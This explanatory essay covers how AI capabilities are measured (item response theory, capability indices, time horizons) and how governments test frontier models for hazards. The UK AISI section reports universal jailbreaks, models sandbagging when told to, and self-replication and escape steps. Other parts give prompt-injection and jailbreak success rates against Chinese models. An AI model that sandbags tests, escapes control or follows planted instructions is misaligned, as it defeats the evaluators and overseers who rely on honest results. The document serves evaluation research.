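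The case for including values in a measure of intelligence is weaker. An agent that sets its own tasks needs preferences, but they needn't be good ones. An intelligent burglar, for example, can plan, learn and adapt to an unfamiliar house. He, Fang and colleagues rank concern for society above concern for oneself, and illustrate the difference with a Chinese saying that the "superior man" is aware of righteousness and the "inferior man" is aware of advantage. That is a moral ranking, and a selfish agent could still be more capable than a public-spirited one. Values matter a great deal in deciding whether to let a robot into a home, so evaluators should test them, but as a propensity rather than a level of intelligence.

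## Can results from different tests be put on one scale?

Evaluators can put results from different tests on one scale if enough systems have taken overlapping tests. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how able each system is. The resulting index is useful for following progress over several years but is a poor guide to which leading system suits a particular job. The size of a gap between scores also depends partly on the mathematics the evaluator chose. CAISI's Keller and colleagues include among the field's open questions how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations.

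### Why averages of percentages mislead

If one system averages 90% and another averages 60% on different tests, the first may be better, or its tests may have been easier. A developer that reports only easy tests will get a high average.

Averages can mislead even when two systems take the same tests. Suppose they score 20% and 60% on a hard test, a gap of 40 points. If the evaluator adds three saturated tests on which both score 99%, the gap between their averages falls to 10 points, although neither system has changed.

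A percentage point also means different things at different places on the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a system's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The bottom of the scale can also differ between tests. Guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### How item response theory works

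Item response theory avoids these problems by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the systems together. A common version uses this formula:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a system answers a question correctly, $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, measures how sharply the question separates systems just above its difficulty from those just below. If a system's ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 73% when $a$ is 1, 95% when $a$ is 3, and 57% when $a$ is 0.3. A question with very low discrimination may be badly worded or depend mostly on luck.

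METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

Suppose an evaluator has 300 questions about train journeys. System A takes the easy and medium ones, and system B takes the medium and hard ones:

| System | Easy (100) | Medium (100) | Hard (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 50 | Not taken | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| B | Not taken | 73 | 50 | 123 of 200 (62%) |

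A has the higher total, but B did better on the questions they share. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose $a$ is 1 for every question, all the questions in a group are equally difficult, and the medium questions have difficulty 0. A gets half of the medium questions right, so its ability is 0. B gets 73% of them right, so its ability is 1.

The evaluator can now work out the other difficulties. A scored 88% on the easy questions, so their difficulty must be 2 units below A's ability, at −2. B scored 50% on the hard questions, so their difficulty equals B's ability, 1. The formula then predicts that A would get 27% of the hard questions right and B 95% of the easy ones. On all 300 questions, A would score 55% and B 73%.

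The medium questions make this possible. Without them, the evaluator couldn't tell whether A scored higher because it was more able or because its test was easier. In practice, software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once by looking for the values that best fit the results.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the differences between them, so it does not change any prediction. A system with an ability of 2 is therefore not twice as able as one with an ability of 1.

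### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues, from Epoch and Google DeepMind, developed the method with funding from DeepMind. They treat each benchmark as a single item and use a model's percentage score in place of the probability of a right answer.

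Their data had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link one benchmark to another. Some scores came from outside sources that tested different models with different software, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect the software.

The estimates are also less certain for new, very hard benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

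In the original units, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch later rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, without changing the models' ranking.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. That month Epoch also adopted a Bayesian method, which treats a model's ability as a range of values with different probabilities. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch made the change to better justify its estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. Under the new method, Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude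 Opus 5.5.

On the formula's curve, no finite ability gives a model exactly a 100% chance of success, so an analyst using this method has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. If $a$ is 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that Epoch's results depend on this choice. The objection will matter more as leading models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

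METR has also started to use a statistical index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues reported alongside time horizons in November 2026. In principle, such an index can include tasks without reliable human completion times, and the lack of those times is a serious limitation of METR's longest tasks. But a point on an index means little to anyone who doesn't already know the models, whereas most people can imagine a task that takes 27 hours.

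### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones.

Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

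The three positive results aren't independent. The ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath, for example, and all three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily train models on checkable answers. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on this setting, which might explain the result. However, WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little data to rule out an acceleration.

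Progress may have accelerated again at Anthropic. METR examined the company's version of the index, the AECI, along with internal training data and interviews with staff. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the increase and reports that other reasonable methods produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution.

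A lower figure is also plausible. METR warned that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks, and that the company's progress before October 2025 was comparatively slow, which makes any later rate look faster. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

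### Rating what each question demands

The ECI can estimate the difficulty of a benchmark only after several models have taken it. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed ADeLe, a method that rates each question by its content instead. This should let an evaluator predict whether a system will succeed on a question that no system has tried.

Prunty and colleagues used this method for the AI profiles in their study of workplace tasks. Experts write a scoring guide for each ability that describes every level from 0 to 5 and gives examples. Prunty and colleagues set their levels roughly by how many people could meet the demand, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. An AI model then applies the guides to existing benchmark questions, and a system's results on those questions show its level on each ability.

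Suppose a question about trains requires level 2 in language, because the request is clear, but level 4 in working memory, because the system must keep track of the traveller's six conditions. A system at level 5 in language and level 2 in working memory will probably fail. A system at level 3 in both would be a better choice, though still a poor one. An index that averaged the two abilities would wrongly rank the first system higher, at 3.5 to 3.

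Prunty and colleagues think predictable failure matters more to an employer than a high average score. If a system fails only when a request has more than four conditions, staff can handle those requests themselves, but if it fails on a random 5% of requests, they have to check all of its work.

Using an AI model to rate questions for other AI models looks circular. Prunty and colleagues answer that human experts write the guides and the rating model only applies them. That resolves part of the problem, but the guides describe what people would find demanding, which may differ from what is hard for AI models. In NIST's *New Report*, the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 leading language models. ADeLe's separate ratings may work better than a single label, but only tests on new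 questions can show that.

Prunty and colleagues tested their version on simulated systems whose abilities they had set in advance, and it recovered those abilities. This is a useful check of the mathematics, but real systems are harder because their failures may not correspond to any of the 18 listed abilities.

### This test, or all questions like it?

Before combining tests, an evaluator has to decide what a single score measures. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state their statistical model and its assumptions. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, how well a system does on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

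Suppose a system answers the 200 train questions ten times each and averages 70%. It has a 95% chance of success on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. The margin of error depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to know:

| Attempts at each question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |

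More attempts at the same 200 questions make the first margin very small, because it reflects only how the system's answers vary between runs. They barely reduce the second, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. To reduce the second margin, the evaluator needs more questions.

One system can clearly outscore another on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that it is better at such questions in general. NIST found pairs of models like this on GPQA-Diamond. A developer needs the margin of error for the benchmark's own questions to say "our model scored higher on this test", but saying "our model is better at science" requires at least the margin for such questions in general.

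NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which extend item response theory. They estimate the difficulty of each question and often give narrower margins of error for generalised accuracy, but they require more assumptions. They can also reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, a group of AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. The models tended to get the same table question consistently right or wrong, while their answers to the same argument question varied more from one attempt to the next.

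NIST's method treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a wider population of possible questions, but the people who write the benchmark don't choose them at random.

### One ability or several?

Using any single index means assuming that one number can describe a system's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they chose the assumption for its simplicity.

A single scale works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their model accounted for 81% of the variation between systems. Their index also tracked METR's time horizons closely ($R^2=0.85$), better than most individual benchmarks did. Together with the earlier finding that many capabilities rise with training compute, this is good evidence of a strong common factor in AI test results.

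There is equally good evidence of uneven ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indices for two subjects:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
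|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

Astra led overall, but a software company might have preferred Fable 5.1. (Lee's overall score for Astra is lower than the 169 that Bogaart and colleagues later gave. Such scores can change as Epoch adds results or revises its method.) Prunty and colleagues also found that the systems they profiled varied more across abilities than across model families.

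The two kinds of evidence are consistent, because the importance of a common factor depends on which systems the evaluator compares. For example, if general ability had a standard deviation of 15 points across all the models of the past few years, and strengths in particular subjects added a standard deviation of 3, general ability would account for 96% of the variation in scores on a subject. Among the current leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. If the subject strengths were as large as before, it would then account for half of the variation.

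So one number can describe the difference between GPT-4 and Astra well and still say little about whether to choose Astra or Fable 5.1.

### Does one point always mean the same amount?

A ranking of AI systems isn't enough to show that progress is accelerating. That claim also assumes that a gain from 130 to 140 is as large as a gain from 160 to 170, which test results alone can't establish.

Suppose a third system, C, joins the train test with an ability of 2. A, B and C are then at 0, 1 and 2, and the gaps look equal. But the evaluator could define a new ability $\Theta=e^{\theta}$ and a new difficulty $D=e^{b}$, and rewrite the formula:

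$$P=\frac{\Theta^{a}}{\Theta^{a}+D^{a}}$$

The three abilities become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so C is now much further ahead of B than B is of A. Both formulas give exactly the same probability for every question, so the equal gaps came from the choice of formula, and no result could favor one formula over the other.

In the original model, when $a$ is 1, a system one unit higher on the scale has 2.7 times the odds of giving a right answer. An employer can't infer from this how much more useful that system would be.

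The choice of units also explains why the ECI rises in roughly straight lines while time horizons rise exponentially. Ho and colleagues convert their score $C$ into a time horizon in minutes with this formula:

$$\text{horizon}=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$$

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 annually, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. People who call AI progress steady and people who call it exponential may therefore be looking at the same models.

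Human time doesn't provide equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates of time horizons also predicted held-out results better. But the steps on Fithian's statistical scale depend on a formula too, so the result is stronger evidence that the two scales disagree than that either has the true intervals.

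A sudden change in the trend is stronger evidence of acceleration than a gradual one, because a smooth change of units can bend a straight line but can't abruptly change its slope. Epoch's pair of straight lines has such an abrupt change around late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, Epoch found that several smooth, upward-bending curves predicted each individual measure about as well, so it isn't certain that the change was abrupt.

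New benchmarks could also create an apparent change. Developers usually design them to separate the best current models, so the set of tests changes along with the models. Item response theory can account for this only if the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched, fits every benchmark.

### Is the common factor an ability?

Larger cities have more dentists, cinemas and buses. A statistician who didn't know the cities' populations could find one factor behind all three numbers, and it would predict the number of bakeries quite well. The factor reflects the size of the city, not an ability to produce dentists and cinemas.

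The common factor in AI results could similarly reflect the amount of computing and data that went into a model, or how hard its developer worked on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Both would raise the ECI, but more computing might improve a model at almost everything, while practice on benchmark-like tasks might improve it at little else.

To tell them apart, evaluators can check whether the index predicts success on work unlike the benchmarks. Its match with METR's time horizons is only modest evidence, because METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with checkable answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks less like the benchmarks, taken from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

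This doesn't refute the index, since better models may still have done better work without reaching the standard. A stronger test would be to give the same tasks to many models with widely spaced ECI scores and see whether the quality of their work rises with the score. If it did, the factor could reasonably be called a general ability, at least for office work of that kind.

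## What do governments test, if not AGI?

Governments mostly test whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it without anyone intending it. They start with a particular harm and identify the abilities it requires, so they don't need to define general intelligence. Their results are good evidence that AI has become far more capable in a few hazardous fields, especially cybersecurity, but weaker evidence of how much the danger has grown, because that also depends on safeguards, defences and the people involved.

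### From a threat to a test

A threat model describes who could use an AI system to cause harm, what harm they could cause, and what steps they would take. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. It has to find a weakness in the hospital's software, write a program that exploits it, spread through the network, and avoid the security staff long enough to do damage. An evaluator asks which of these steps are hard for the gang, tests whether an AI system can do them, and judges how much the system's help would change the gang's chance of success.

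Suppose the gang's chances of success at the four steps are 90%, 90%, 50% and 10%, and the steps are independent. The whole attack then succeeds about 4% of the time. An AI system that made the first step certain would raise this to only 4.5%, while one that raised the last step to 50% would raise it to about 20%. The evaluator should therefore concentrate on the last step, even if the system's most impressive skill is finding weaknesses.

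DeepMind's protocol for measuring general intelligence would compare the same system with a cross-section of adults. That comparison is not much use for assessing hazards, because most people couldn't attack a hospital's network at all. Evaluators of hazards compare AI with specialists, to see whether it could replace scarce expertise, or give novices access to the AI, to see whether they can do things they couldn't do before.

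The two kinds of evaluator also differ on elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a system's abilities. A determined attacker will try many prompts and tools, so a hazard test should find the most that a system can do. If the evaluator makes little effort, a low score is poor evidence of safety. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the US testing centre models with reduced or no safeguards for this reason. Evaluators can then test the safeguards separately.

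### Britain's first public record

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023 and published its first overall results in December 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems and combines several methods because each misses something.

Automatically marked questions and exercises test particular knowledge and skills and are easy to repeat. Longer written tasks test whether a system can apply its knowledge, for example by writing step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. Agent tasks require the system to act in a simulated environment, such as a computer network. Specialists attack the system's safeguards, and the institute also runs uplift studies.

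| Tasks | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts' score (2022) | 60% above it (2025) |

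The last row is a comparison with people, most of whom held doctorates in relevant subjects. They scored 38% on average, so a model 60% above them scored about 61%, not 98%. The biology set has more than 280 questions on subjects from experiment design to the output of computer programs. That breadth probably favours a model over a specialist who knows one of these subjects extremely well.

UK AISI also asked systems for advice on experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44%, and the best systems scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. Such advice is closer to the help a novice would need, but AI judges marked the answers, and the institute says that checking such judges is still a major task. For written protocols, the institute had people carry out a selection of them in a real laboratory to confirm that the instructions could work.

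In self-replication, an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there. The best systems did well at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to keep access to it. To actually escape, a system would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing, so a 60% success rate on separate exercises doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape.

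UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting around a system's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. The effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a system released six months later.

The institute also found that some models could sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they were able to, when researchers told them to. Detection was less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. The institute had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. If one did, it could pass a hazard test and be wrongly cleared for release.

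UK AISI doesn't test for AGI, but it thinks it plausible that current trends will lead to abilities widely recognised as AGI, and it wants governments to see those trends. Its hour-long software tasks could be used unchanged in a test of general ability.

### Cyber tasks under a fixed budget

UK AISI's 2026 findings on cybersecurity show much faster progress. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to self-contained tasks in which a system must find and exploit a weakness. It reports 80% horizons instead of METR's usual 50% ones. The 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was 16 minutes.

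In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Leaving out any one model kept this second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute couldn't tell whether they had started a faster trend or were exceptions to the old one.

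These figures depend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, including its reasoning, so the limit determines how long it can work. If a model would solve 95% of eight-hour tasks with no limit, but a fifth of its successful attempts need more than 2.5 million tokens, then it solves 76% with the limit. Its 80% horizon falls below eight hours, although its ability is the same.

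UK AISI limits how many tokens each model can use so that it can compare models released at different times. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate their time horizons from these tasks. But an attacker can use more tokens. The institute allows up to 100 million in its larger simulations and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

The budget limit affects the trend in time horizons as well as their level. Recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a fixed low budget probably hides some of the progress between them. The published doubling time may therefore be too long. Evaluators could check this by reporting time horizons at two or three budgets, if the tasks were difficult enough.

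The institute currently has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt. The results show that these models can handle tasks of this length, but they give almost no upper bound on the models' abilities. The institute had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so its human times have the same problem as METR's.

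UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a system has to carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an imitation company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In both ranges, the attacker already had a way in and nobody was defending the network. For the hospital gang, these results would provide a good deal of evidence about spreading through a network but very little about avoiding the security staff. UK AISI is adding active defences to make the ranges more realistic.

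### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The US programme began with similar aims, but the Trump administration has since renamed it twice and changed its emphasis. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation.

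The testing continued and grew. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reports that the new administration renegotiated the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

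Most of those results are not public. The centre has published much more about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material it was given. Those DeepSeek models are now old, and CAISI evaluated a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

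The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models and allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. However, it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

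CAISI's comparison of overall ability uses a scale on which every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, a model 100 points higher should solve 64% of them, and one 400 points higher should solve 91%. The scale measures general capability, much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, so CAISI's work extends beyond particular threats.

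Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own simulated attacks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and never got past Claude's. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Safeguards on an open-weight model offer limited protection anyway, because someone who runs it on their own computers can remove them.

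CAISI published the GLM-5.3 assessment under that name on 17 September. By 28 October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The reason was almost certainly the executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

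No test result prompted the change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". The White House argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first used the older term. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already called artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of goals set by people, which would include a railway's journey planner. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, a far higher standard than AGI.

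The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 60 days ended in late November, but Giella was still giving the existing definition in early December. When an American agency writes that it has evaluated "super intelligence", the term can refer to any kind of AI.

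### Does the AI make a difference?

A system may be able to provide harmful instructions that anyone could find in a library. Uplift studies account for this by comparing people who use the system with people who use other available means, usually the internet.

In one such study, UK AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for a difficult biological procedure. The odds of producing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. What this means in practice depends on how many people succeed without AI:

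| Success with the internet only | Success with AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |

The same ratio can therefore describe a small change or a very large one, so readers also need the two success rates. Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. In other internal studies, novices with AI managed some hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But greater persistence may explain both their heavier use of AI and their success. Researchers would have to compare randomly assigned groups to separate these explanations.

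In November 2026 CAISSI published draft guidance on this kind of evaluation, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI-driven" here simply means "AI-driven". Shared guidance would be useful because several choices in designing an uplift study can change the result. The participants might be members of the public or trained scientists. The comparison group might have only a search engine, or an older, publicly available AI model. If it has the older model, the study measures what the new release adds, not what AI adds altogether.

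AI's effect is hardest to measure on tasks where success is rare. Suppose only 1% of novices can do a task unaided and AI raises this to 4.5%. With 50 people in each group, the evaluator should expect about two successes with AI and one or none without it, far too few to tell a real effect from luck. The evaluator can recruit thousands of people, or use an easier task and hope that the result also holds for the hard one. Most will choose the easier task, because laboratory studies are slow and expensive.

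Question-based tests cost even less to run. CAISSI's first benchmark with the data company Scale AI, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that models averaged about 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%. Scale describes the test as a way to study uplift for novices, but no novices take part, so it can show only that a model has useful knowledge. The test provides more information about propensity, or how models tend to behave. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

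### Europe's legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk that the most capable general-purpose models could harm public health, safety, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations (individual calculations).

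For a typical language model, a common approximation of this total is:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the values the model adjusts as it learns) and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data would take about $6.3\times10^{24}$, which is below it.

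Before training begins, a developer can calculate how much computing power it will use, and nobody has to agree on a test of ability first. Computing power is also a reasonable first guide to ability, since many capabilities rise with it. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing each year, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. It will also include more and more models that are no longer remarkable. The EU AI Act partly allows for this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself.

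Developers of designated models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details these requirements. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Signatories should match their elicitation to the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model. They should bring in independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. They report the results to the EU AI Office before the model goes on sale.

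Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can demand information, carry out its own evaluations and impose fines. Its formal powers are stronger than those of its British and American counterparts, though under the Code developers do most of the testing.

Developers apply the same theory in their own safety policies. They decide in advance which level of a dangerous ability would require stronger safeguards, and test each new model against it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls an ability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the rules for handling dangerous organisms.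 Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines work similarly. The main weakness of the companies' policies is that the developer usually sets the threshold, judges whether its model has reached it, and loses money if that judgment delays a release.

### Voluntary access and unpublished results

Government testing was meant to provide a check on the companies, but in Britain and the United States it depends largely on their cooperation. The US order of June 2026 on advanced models lets the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, but developers still submit them voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A company that expected a bad result could delay or refuse access.

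NIST responds that cooperation works. Companies have handed over unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and the agreements can change as AI does. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time of the May agreements, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI". The more than 40 completed evaluations are a substantial record, and a company's engineers might help less if the law required access. But that count doesn't show which models companies never offered the government, or which tests they declined. Companies could still volunteer more help under a law that guaranteed basic access.

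Outsiders also see little of what the tests find. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration about the reported instruction and praised the centre's work (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

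CAISI still published some assessments during the pause. It assessed GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, and published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. However, every model-specific report that NIST lists since June is about a Chinese model. The two items listed after the GLM-5.3 assessment are guidance documents, one on handling incidents in AI training and evaluation and the other the draft on uplift.

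Governments have good reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. UK AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, and its 2025 report gave general trends without ranking developers. Published questions would also soon end up in models' training data, making the test less reliable. These reasons apply much more to tasks than to scores. In its 2026 cyber results, UK AISI named the models and gave their success rates without revealing how to carry out an attack. CAISI has done the same for Chinese models, and could probably do so for American ones once their developers have had time to fix any weakness it found.

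### Whose models, and which threats?

The emphasis on Chinese models may reflect national interest. CAISI's agreements are supposed to help the government understand international competition in AI, as well as risk. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises the centre for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones, as part of a "fight to maintain American leadership in AI". This role gives CAISI a reason to publicise the faults of foreign models and stay quiet about those of American ones.

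The results don't look like simple propaganda, since some of them favor Chinese models. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was only months behind the American models it resembled, and that it resisted some attacks better than rival Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The emphasis on Chinese models is also practical, since anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Researchers in other countries can also download the model and repeat much of the work.

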